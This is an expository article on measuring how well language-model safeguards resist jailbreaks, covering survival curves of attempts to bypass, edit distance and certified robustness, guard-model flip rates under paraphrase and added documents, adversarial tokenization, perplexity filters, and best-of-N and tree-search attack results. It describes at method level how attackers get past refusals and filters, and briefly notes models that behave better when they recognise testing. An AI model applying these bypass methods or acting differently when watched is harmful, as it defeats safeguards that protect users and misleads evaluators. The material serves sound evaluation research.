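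Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the most that a single result can change belief within a fixed budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that a system is unsafe once the unsafe rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur concludes, no *passive benchmark* (a prompt list fixed in advance) of feasible size can show that a system is safe, and developers need other kinds of evidence. Whether this applies to the worst harms depends on how rare they are, and nobody has good figures for that. The budget is also an assumption. Feng and colleagues made far more than 100,000 attempts, so computing power alone doesn't impose that limit, but writing 100,000 prompts that really differ from one another is much harder.

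A single successful bypass in the 520-prompt example would also be weak evidence about the harm rate, since it would multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by only 1.54. But if testers can reproduce the bypass, it proves that the system can give the harmful response, a possibility that no number of failed attempts can rule out.

### Why the choice of attack matters

The same formula works for a whole attack campaign. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign then provides

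|log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]| bits

of evidence that the system is acceptable, where each bit halves the odds that it is unsafe. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits. One clean run takes someone from a 50 percent belief that the system is unsafe to 10 percent. In Kaur's passive benchmark with harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same.

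If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, a failed campaign provides zero bits of evidence about whether the system is safe, because the attack succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, five failed campaigns together provide 2.92 bits, less than a single failure provides with rates of 0.9 and 0.1. A high success rate against known weak systems is therefore not enough to make an attack a good test. The tester also has to know how often the attack succeeds against systems whose risk is acceptable.

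Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the formula, and real ones are hard to get. To measure q₁, a laboratory must run the campaign against a reference model it knows to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. If the target recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, the q₁ measured on the reference model will be too high for the target, and a campaign that finds no bypass will look more reassuring than it should.

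If an expert sends a hundred inputs, adjusting each to the last response, the whole campaign counts as one trial in this calculation. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert, or at least with nothing carried over from the first. Counting the hundred inputs as a hundred independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Requests that outlast the test

In most tests, some requests get through and others stay blocked. Suppose a tester makes up to 100 attempts on each of ten requests, stopping work on each request at its first success. Four requests get through, at attempts 2, 5, 9 and 40, and the other six are still blocked after 100 attempts.

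The mean number of attempts among the successes is 14, but the median across all requests is more than 100. If an improved safeguard blocks all 100 attempts at the request that previously succeeded on attempt 40, the mean drops to 5.3, and the better safeguard appears easier to beat.

Counting the six blocked requests as 100 attempts each gives a mean of 65.6. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a paper on attacking image classifiers, first averaged over successful attacks only, then added figures that counted each failure as the maximum of 10,000 queries. Counting failures at the limit is better than leaving them out, but 65.6 is still only a lower bound on the true mean, and it depends on where the tester chose to stop. Costs can also be lower bounds. For some systems on FAR.AI's leaderboard, a universal jailbreak is known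 only to cost more than a certain dollar amount.

Medical researchers have long dealt with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They plot a *survival curve*, the share of patients who have not yet had the event of interest at each point in time. For jailbreaks, S(k) is the share of requests that have not got through after k attempts:

| Attempts (k) | Requests still blocked | S(k) | ASR@k |
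|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 8 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 7 | 70% | 30% |
| 40 | 6 | 60% | 40% |
| 100 | 6 | 60% | 40% |

ASR@k is 1 − S(k), so a plot of ASR@k against k is the survival curve turned upside down. The median is the number of attempts at which S(k) reaches 50 percent. Here S(k) is still at 60 percent when the test ends, so the tester should report the median as "more than 100".

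When the tester stops work on some requests early, simple counting no longer gives the curve. The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain for cancer studies. It multiplies the shares that survive each successive event:

S(k) = the product, over every j up to k, of (1 − d_j/n_j),

where n_j is the number of requests still under test just before attempt j and d_j is the number that first get through at that attempt. In the example, this is 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7, or 60 percent, as before. Now suppose that the tester had abandoned one of the six blocked requests after 20 attempts. Only six requests would remain under test at attempt 40, so the last factor would be 5/6 and S(100) would be 58 percent. The abandoned request counts for the 20 attempts it survived and drops out after that.

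The method assumes that the abandoned requests would have succeeded about as quickly as the ones that stayed in the test. If a tester gives up on requests that look hopeless, the remaining requests are easier than average, and the curve overstates how quickly the whole set would succeed. Using the same limit for every request avoids this problem.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied survival curves to AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies on each of 176 harmful prompts, with up to ten conversational turns per strategy, and stopped at the first success. If all ten strategies failed, the result was censored. The curves count strategies, so ten strategies can mean up to a hundred turns. The paper summarises each curve in one number by adding up the attack success rates after one strategy, two strategies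 and so on up to the limit. This number distinguishes between systems that end with the same attack success rate but are bypassed at different speeds.

The curve also needs an interval, especially when there are few requests. With the formula that Talokar and colleagues use, the 95 percent interval for ASR@100 in the ten-request example runs from about 17 to 75 percent. The table describes these ten requests well, but it is a much less reliable guide to similar requests.

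Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a single score that combines success with effort. A failed request scores 0, and a successful one scores 1 − 0.2 × (K/N)², where K is the number of calls to the model after the first and N is the maximum number of these extra calls allowed. Including the failures removes the bias in the mean, but the penalty for extra calls is small. In the ten-request example, with N = 99, the score is 39.7 percent, compared with 40 percent if all four successes had come on the first attempt. The survival curve shows that difference much more clearly.

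### Near-copies and effective sample size

The rule of three requires independent attempts, but test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt. If 300 versions always succeed or fail together, 300 failed attempts provide only as much evidence as one, and the upper bound on the bypass rate is 95 percent.

For less extreme cases, statisticians use the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 unrelated ones. The upper bound from a test with no bypasses then rises from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. Kaur treats this correction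 as a rough guide and recommends calculating the reported interval from a model of the clustering itself. The 176 prompts in Talokar and colleagues' test are 44 tasks in four versions each, so they probably provide less information than 176 unrelated tasks would.

Repeated responses to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced at least one response worse than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were bad. The figures are enough to estimate the percentage of prompts that can cause a failure, from 0.33 to 3.09 percent, but not how often a user would see one.

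### What a stronger attack can do

Even a large test with independent attempts only bounds the success rate of the attack used. Three of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran against Llama 2 succeeded on none of the 50 requests, according to the same judge as before, so the upper bound for each is 5.8 percent. A fourth attack, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario, succeeded on 30 percent of the same requests. The zeros also depend on the judge. One of the three attacks scored 66 percent under a cruder judge that counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success.

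Talokar and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models. They compared their own attack with one designed for chatbots, allowing five strategies for each, and scored how fully the agent carried out each harmful task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.2 out of 100 under the chatbot attack and 28.0 under theirs. A developer who had run only the chatbot attack would have seen a reassuringly low score. A confidence interval would not have shown that this score understated the risk, because it covers only sampling variation within the test.

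Testing many attacks helps, but the bound then applies to their average success rate. Suppose a tester has a library of 1,000 attacks and makes 299 attempts, choosing an attack at random each time. If all 299 fail, the upper bound on the average success rate is 1 percent. Ten attacks in the library could still work every time, and a real attacker would not choose at random.

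## How small a change defeats a safeguard

A count of attempts treats all inputs alike, whether an input differs from a blocked one by a single letter or has nothing in common with it. Edit distance to bypass measures the size of the change. For a blocked input x, it is

d*(x) = min { d(x, x′) : x′ gets through and keeps the harmful meaning of x },

where d(x, x′) is the number of edits between the two texts. The condition on meaning is there because a good filter should let a text through once someone has edited the harm out of it. A person or a model has to judge whether the meaning survived, and mistakes in that judgment change the result. If the system's responses vary at random, the tester also needs a rule for "gets through", such as success in at least half of repeated attempts.

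### Counting edits

The usual count is the *Levenshtein distance*, in which each inserted, deleted or substituted character is one edit. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. Reducing i characters to nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. The other values follow from

D(i, j) = D(i−1, j−1) if character i of one text matches character j of the other,

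D(i, j) = 1 + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)] if they differ.

The three options in the brackets correspond to a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. This table applies the rule to "bread" and "beard":

| | – | b | e | a | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| r | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| a | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
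| d | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right-hand cell gives a distance of 2, one edit for deleting the r and one for reinserting it after the a. The *Hamming distance*, which allows only substitutions, is 3, because the words differ in three positions.

A computer can measure the distance between two given texts almost instantly by filling in such a table, but finding the closest text that gets past the safeguard is hard.

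### Characters, words, tokens and meaning

The same recurrence works on whole words. Suppose someone asks the library chatbot "who dies". Four rewrites of the question have these distances from the original:

| Rewrite | Characters | Words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| who diees | 1 | 1 | same |
| who dyes | 1 | 1 | different |
| who perishes | 5 | 1 | same |
| name the victim | 12 | 3 | nearly the same |

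"Who dyes" is one of the two closest rewrites by number of characters changed, although it asks about something else. "Name the victim" is the farthest, but answering it would spoil the novel just as well. Testers can compare meanings with an *embedding* model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between the lists depends on which embedding model is used, and it is harder to interpret than a count of changed characters.

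Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so an edit distance counted in tokens can differ from one counted in characters or words. If a tokenizer keeps "dies" whole but splits "diees" into "di" and "ees", one extra letter produces a token distance of 2 (a substitution and an insertion). In some papers on edit distance, however, "token" means a word between two spaces.

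### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the edit distance to bypass, and a failed attack gives no bound because a better attack might have succeeded with the same number of edits.

A lower bound requires a *certificate*, a proof that no change up to a stated size, called the *certified radius*, alters the safeguard's decision on a given input. If the radius is two edits and the closest known bypass is seven edits away, the true minimum is between three and seven. Either the attack missed a closer bypass or the proof is too cautious, but we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

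Researchers who relied on attacks alone to measure robustness have often been too optimistic. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that a robustness score from one particular attack may be a loose bound that overstates the defence's strength. The paper cites work showing that 18 proposed defences, mostly for image classifiers, were weaker than their inventors had reported.

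Certificates have a different weakness because they ignore meaning. A certificate with a radius of one character around "who dies" guarantees that the filter also blocks "who dyes", which it should allow.

### A certificate for character edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify small text classifiers with a method called LipsLev. A classifier gives each possible label a score, and the *margin* is the lead of the correct label over its closest rival. Suppose one edit can change the margin by at most G. Then k edits can change it by at most kG, which gives

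certified radius = ⌊margin / G⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a margin of 2.6 and G = 1, no two edits can change the label.

G is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input changes. To find it, Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate a limit on how much each layer of the network can magnify a difference between two inputs, then multiply these limits together. Because the network turns text into sequences of vectors, they use an extension of Levenshtein distance that applies to such sequences. One pass through the network then gives the radius for any number of edits.

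Ordinary training makes G far too large for the method to work. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, an ordinary network labelled 89 percent of sentences correctly, but its G was about 2,850 and the method certified none of them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below, but the resulting network labelled only 63 percent of sentences correctly.

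They tested the method on four datasets with small networks that read one character at a time. In this table, the "attack" columns show the share of texts that the network still labelled correctly under a strong attack, and the "certified" columns show the share for which the method proved that no attack of that size could succeed. Each dataset's figures come from the version of the network with the best certified rate at two edits.

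| Dataset | No edits | One edit: attack | One edit: certified | Two edits: attack | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 69.6% | 61.2% | 28.7% | 52.2% | 6.8% |
| Fake-News (news articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

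Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried every possible single edit, which shows how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the proof. On AG-News, this meant checking up to 85,686 variants of a single text. The exact share of texts that no single edit could defeat was 62.1 percent, so the attack had found almost every weakness and nearly the whole gap came from the proof. The other three datasets gave the same result, although Fake-News had hardly any gap. With two edits there are too many variants to check, so the exact figure is unknown.

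The share of texts the method can certify falls quickly as the edit distance grows. On a larger sample of 1,000 Fake-News articles, it certified 76 percent at two edits, 24 percent at five and 4 percent at ten. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them.

A certified rate also has to be read alongside accuracy, because a filter that blocks every input has a perfect certificate but is useless. One training setting produced a network with certificates for 55.7 percent of the SST-2 sentences, far more than any network in the table. But it gave nearly every sentence the same label, and a classifier that always gives the more common label is right 55.7 percent of the time.

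### A certificate for word edits

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applies *randomized smoothing* to an existing classifier. The system makes many copies of a text, deletes each word of each copy with a fixed probability q, classifies what is left, and returns the label with the most votes. Because q is between 80 and 95 percent, most copies contain only a few of the original words.

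Suppose an attacker replaces r words. A copy loses all r of them with probability q^r, and such a copy is no different from one made from the original text. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − q^r of the votes. In the worst case, all of these votes move from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2(1 − q^r). If a is the winner's share of the votes and b the runner-up's, the label can't change as long as

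a − b > 2(1 − q^r).

Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊log_q[(2 − a + b)/2]⌋.

Huang and colleagues prove that insertions and deletions do no more damage than the same number of substitutions, so the radius covers any mixture of the three. With q = 0.9, a = 0.98 and b = 0.02, the formula gives 6.2, so the certificate covers up to six word edits. The system estimates a and b from 4,000 random copies, so its certificate holds with 95 percent confidence, whereas LipsLev's holds with certainty.

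For the underlying classifier, they used RoBERTa, a language model much larger than the LipsLev networks:

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Deletion rate | Median certified radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 80% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 90% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (email spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 90% | 6 |
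| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 90% | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 95% | 8 |

The two medians of 6 are the highest possible at a deletion rate of 90 percent. Even if every copy votes for the same label, the formula gives 6.6, which rounds down to 6. A larger radius needs a higher deletion rate, which leaves the classifier even less text.

Smoothing reduced accuracy the most on IMDB, where one word can determine whether a review is positive. Huang and colleagues also tested the smoothed IMDB classifier beyond its certified radius, using five published attacks that could change more than two words. Accuracy fell from 88 percent to between 50 and 82 percent, depending on the attack. The unprotected classifier did much worse, falling to 8 percent under the worst attack.

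A certificate with a radius of two words can cover a very large number of character edits, because changing any number of letters within a word counts as one word edit. But inserting a single space in the middle of a word splits it into two words, which uses up both edits.

### Why these proofs don't cover chatbots

LipsLev works only for simple networks. Modern language models are transformers, and the standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method has no G to divide by. The tokenizer is another obstacle because changing one letter can regroup the characters around it. Even with simple networks, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that extra layers reduced both accuracy and certified rates.

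Smoothing works with any classifier, so a developer could apply it to an input filter, but each message would then need thousands of classifications. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) starts from the certificate in *CERT-ED* and develops a substitute that takes less computation but, for text, covers only insertions. The chatbot itself is harder to protect this way, because it can't give a useful answer to a message with nine in ten of its words deleted.

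The proposals for language models involve a similar trade-off. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), each copy of the input keeps a random selection of its tokens, and the system votes across the copies on whether the input is safe or harmful. If a copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens and an attacker has changed five, the copy avoids all five 58 percent of the time. If every copy keeps all 100, the changed tokens are always included and the method can certify nothing. The proof assumes the attacker modifies tokens already in the input. Huang and colleagues object to certificates limited to substitutions, because inserting a single word invalidates them.

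SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote, has a certificate that depends on an assumption about the attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states it for attacks that append a string of text to a request. The string must be *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack stops working once k or more of its characters have changed. If each of N copies then resists the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of them resist is

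Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

With ten copies and α = 0.8, the result is 99.4 percent. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) weakens the assumption by allowing a small probability ε that an attack still works after k changes. This is more realistic, but k and ε still describe the attack rather than the model. The proof doesn't cover a request in ordinary prose, which usually survives a few typing errors.

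No one has proved that a large chatbot will keep refusing a request after wording changes large enough to matter. Researchers have instead measured how often rewording a request changes the decisions of the chatbot's filters.

### How often verdicts flip

The *flip rate* is the share of inputs whose verdict changes after a modification that should make no difference. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured it for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. The study tested five models as filters: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Each filter judged 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five passages from Wikipedia.

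Adding passages of text flipped the filters' verdicts on 10.9 percent of requests on average, with rates from 3 to 24 percent across the filters. When the filters judged chatbots' responses instead, 8.4 percent of verdicts flipped. A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and random passages caused flips too.

A flip can also correct a mistake, so the rate alone doesn't show whether a filter got worse. She and her colleagues therefore checked how often flips replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. On harmful requests, 72 percent did. In a sample of 150 flips on responses, 64 percent did. On harmless requests that merely look suspicious, only 33 percent did. This is probably because encyclopedic text pushes the filters towards "safe", which is the right verdict for harmless requests but not for harmful ones.

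Neither of two simple remedies solved the problem. More reasoning lowered the larger gpt-oss model's flip rates by only 0.5 points for requests and 1.5 points for responses. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced flips on requests for three of the five filters, but it increased the share of flips that were for the worse for four of the five.

Edit distance would be a poor measure of the change in this experiment. Each passage has at least 1,000 characters, so the modified input is more than 5,000 edits from the original, even though the request inside it is unchanged. *Overflip* (2026) also studies filters whose verdicts change as an input gets longer while its instructions stay intact. For such failures, the length at which the verdict first changes is a more useful measure than the number of edits.

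Rewording causes flips as well. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports results for six filter models on paraphrases with the same meaning, grouped by the filter's confidence in its original verdict:

| Filter | Flips when confidently unsafe | Flips when unsure | Flips when confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% |
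| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% |

Confident "safe" verdicts almost never flipped, while confident "unsafe" verdicts flipped about half the time. Several of the percentages are simple fractions, such as 3/4 and 5/6, which suggests that some groups contained few texts. The difference between the outer columns is too large for small groups to explain, but the ranking of the filters may not be reliable.

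These results depend on whether the paraphrases kept their meaning. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, checked this by hand for four commercial moderation services. The services' verdicts mostly stayed the same when one sentence was translated into German and back. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the text, three of the four services changed most of their "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". OpenAI's service flagged only 35 percent of the Reddit comments it had flagged before. In a sample of 100 harmful Reddit comments, the paraphrase had removed the harm from 16, so some of the changed verdicts were correct, but far too few to explain a drop of 65 percentage points.

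Achara and Chhabra's own robustness score is the difference between the average verdict before and after paraphrasing, so flips in opposite directions can cancel out. If ten comments change from unsafe to safe and ten others from safe to unsafe, their score is zero, while the flip rate includes all twenty.

### The same text in different tokens

The model's input can also change while the character distance stays at zero, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A tokenizer normally uses one standard split. The Llama 3 tokenizer divides "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" would spell the same word. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck measured how three small open models responded as the split moved further from the standard one. Their edit distance counts inserted tokens but not deleted ones.

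On 15 ordinary multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell gradually with distance, so the models still understood text in unfamiliar splits. On one harmful request, compliance tended to rise with distance, but for Llama it later fell again, perhaps because the model understood the text less well. On a public set of harmful requests, useful compliance averaged about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 with standard splits. With splits chosen to weaken the refusal, it averaged 0.28 for Llama, 0.15 for Gemma and 0.21 for OLMo.

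Safety training had therefore covered the usual way of splitting text into tokens much better than the alternatives. This gap matters more when the attacker runs an open model and can choose the tokens directly. Users of a hosted chatbot normally send text, which the provider's tokenizer splits.

### Measuring naturalness instead of closeness

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, drop the comparison with an original text. Their attacker can send anything that looks enough like text people really write. To measure this, they counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens from websites, books, code and other sources. The probability of a token given the one before it is

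P(second | first) = count of the pair / count of the first token.

Boreiko and colleagues add one to the count of each pair of adjacent tokens so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. The *perplexity* of a stretch of text is the geometric mean of 1/P over its pairs, where P is a pair's probability, so unusual combinations give a high value. An input fails if any eight tokens in a row reach a perplexity of 38,276. The researchers chose this limit to let 99.9 percent of normal text through.

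Suppose five of the seven pairs have a probability of one in a hundred and the other two one in a billion. The perplexity is (100⁵ × 10¹⁸)^(1/7), or 10,000, and the text passes. Replacing one of the more common pairs with a third one-in-a-billion pair raises the perplexity to 100,000, and the text fails. A short run of gibberish is therefore enough to get a message rejected, however normal the rest of it is.

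The test used five attacks, ten open models and 300 harmful requests. The limit stopped nearly all inputs from the two attacks that produce gibberish when those attacks were not adapted to it. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to stay within the limit, the strongest one still had an average success rate of 82 percent, compared with 89 percent without the limit. The attacks designed to produce fluent text had average success rates of only 10 to 19 percent.

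A stricter limit is more effective but rejects more ordinary messages. In a smaller test with 50 requests, the strongest attack rarely succeeded on more than a quarter of requests against Llama 2 7B when the limit let 95 percent of normal text through. A naturalness score also partly measures how well the text collection covers the user's language. The collection is officially English, and the original limit rejected 0.3 percent of the test requests in English, 29 percent in German translation and 69 percent in Finnish, but none in Chinese.

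### Attackers who don't stay close

The main objection to edit distance is that real attackers have no reason to make small changes. Gilmer and colleagues made this argument about image classifiers, where many researchers studied changes too small for people to see. They grouped attackers by which inputs each can use. The most restricted attackers must start with a given input and change it without anyone noticing. Some may change that input visibly if they preserve its content. Others may send any input that looks unsuspicious, or any input that contains what they want to deliver. The least restricted can send anything.

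Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers write messages from scratch. Knocking over a stop sign is an easier way to fool a self-driving car than putting carefully designed stickers on the sign.

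In most jailbreaks, the attacker wants an answer to a harmful request and can word it in any way that still asks for it. Usually nobody compares the new wording with an earlier one. Edit distance is also a poor measure of effort, because a program can rewrite a whole paragraph as easily as it can change a letter. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may make many edits, in which case their certificate no longer applies.

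Gilmer and colleagues see a reason to study small changes, though they object to presenting the work as security research without a realistic attacker. In a closing passage that Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019) reprinted, they write that errors found by a deliberate search are "still just errors" and worth removing where possible. The experiments on filters support this view, since a Wikipedia passage can flip a verdict when nobody is trying to cause a failure. Ordinary users also make typos and reword their questions, and they should get consistent treatment.

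When a filter gives opposite verdicts on two nearly identical texts, the small difference between them must be the cause, which gives the developer a useful clue. Achara and Chhabra suggest keeping such texts as a benchmark for later versions of the filter. But a greater edit distance to the nearest bypass doesn't necessarily mean greater security. If the library's filter only looks for the word "dies", a misspelling one edit away gets through. The librarian can increase the distance by adding common misspellings to the list, but a reader who types "name the victim" will still get the ending on the first try.

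## Experiments that count attempts

An attacker who can freely reword a request has little reason to look for the smallest change that works, but every new wording still takes an attempt. Many experiments therefore count attempts and ignore how much the input changed. Their results depend heavily on how the attacker produces each new attempt, whether by random variation or by writing a new message in response to the last refusal.

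### Random variation

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran an early large experiment of this kind in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They sent each of 159 HarmBench requests to a model up to 10,000 times, randomly changing the text each time, and stopped when an automated judge flagged a reply as harmful. People then reviewed every flagged reply.

When the researchers sent each request once and unaltered, 0.6 percent got through to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With random changes, ASR@100 was 41 percent and ASR@10,000 was 78 percent. For GPT-4o the two figures were 50 and 89 percent, and a run with 100 attempts per request cost about $9. At least half of the requests got through within 10,000 attempts on each of the eight systems they tested with text, including 52 percent on a version of Llama 3 with a published defence added. These models are long out of date, so the rates are a poor guide to current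 ones, but the way success rises with the number of attempts has held up better.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula

−ln(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b),

where a sets the level of the curve and b sets how fast success grows with the number of attempts N. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet correspond to an a of about 3.2 and a b of about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts −ln(ASR) nearly in half, which puts the success rate at about 62 percent after 1,000 attempts and would put it at 88 percent after 100,000. When the ASR is close to 100 percent, −ln(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so the formula turns into the power law for the share of requests still holding. Biroli, who disputes that the exponent stays fixed, reports that the alternative model also describes random text changes like the ones in this experiment.

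Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the text results at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates. This may be partly because of how they drew the curves. They shuffled each request's recorded attempts many times and averaged the results, but each run had ended at its first success, so shuffling could only move that success earlier. A request that first got through on attempt 80 counts as a success by attempt 40 in half of the shuffles. The curves are therefore probably too high before their final point and rise too slowly toward it.

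Randomly changing the input raised the success rate much more than resending the same request unchanged. When Hughes and colleagues minimized the randomness in the models' word choice, the final success rate on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

They also ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took. The rankings for different models mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.8, so a request that is hard to get past one model tends to be hard to get past the others. A test set chosen because its requests were hard to get past last year's model will therefore probably overstate the resistance of this year's model too.

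Because nothing carries over from one attempt to the next, this design isolates the effect of persistence. Its success rates are a minimum for what a capable attacker could achieve with the same number of attempts, since that attacker would learn from earlier ones.

### Attacks that learn from refusals

Other attacks use each refusal to write the next input, so their attempts are not independent. In June 2026, AI4I (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, published a test of such attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), by the head of the institute's AI security lab, later added Fable 5.1. The institute is independent of Anthropic, though the lab develops the testing tool it used.

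The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open model without safety training wrote the attacks, and an automated scorer rated the replies to steer the search. Franco counted an apparent success only if at least four of five models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful after the search.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which develops several inputs at once for up to three steps | 8.52% (667 of 7,826) | 5.02% (393 of 7,826) | 8.75% (685 of 7,826) |
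| Repeated refinement, for up to twelve steps | 7.66% (333 of 4,346) | 4.70% (177 of 3,766) | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% (235 of 7,826) | 0.42% (33 of 7,826) | 7.63% (597 of 7,826) |
| Six fixed disguises, with no feedback | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) | not run |

The success rates for tree search and the disguises are based on different definitions of an attempt. Franco counts a whole tree search as one attempt, so 8.52 percent is the share of requests that got through. Each of the six disguises counts as a separate attempt, which gives 46,956 attempts on the same 7,826 requests. If all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, the disguises got 1 percent of requests through, which is six times the rate in the table but still far below the rate for tree search.

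The tree search got 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 at the first step, and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1. (These totals don't match the 393 and 685 confirmed successes in the table. An earlier, more lenient panel of judges could explain the extra successes for Fable 5 but not the missing ones for Fable 5.1.) The second and third steps together increased the number of successes by 93 percent for Fable 5 and 84 percent for Fable 5.1, so the counts don't support Franco's conclusion that further steps gain an attacker little very well. The search also never went beyond three steps, so its results can't show what more steps would add.

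The chance of success per step fell after the first step. At that step, 3.2 percent of requests got through to Fable 5. Of the requests that remained, 3.0 percent got through over the next two steps combined. The rate could have fallen because the easy requests had already got through, so to find out whether feedback from the refusals helped, a tester would have to repeat the attack without using the replies.

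False alarms probably made some of the rates too low. The repeated-refinement attack stopped as soon as its scorer marked a reply as a success, but the panel upheld only 15.5 percent of those verdicts for Opus 4.8. On these figures, about 1,800 of the 4,346 searches ended with a reply that the panel then rejected, and some of them would presumably have succeeded if they had continued. Hughes and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale, and they warn against reading the plateaus in their curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 as a limit on the attack. The curves levelled off because human reviewers rejected some successes after the runs had ended.

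The most surprising figure in the table is the 7.63 percent success rate for a single persuasive rewording against Fable 5.1, eighteen times the rate for the older Fable 5. A curve over refinement steps hardly shows this weakness, because the attack has only one step. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model on Fable 5.1 and didn't rerun it on Fable 5. But with the same change of attacker, the tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent, which a stronger attacker alone would not produce.

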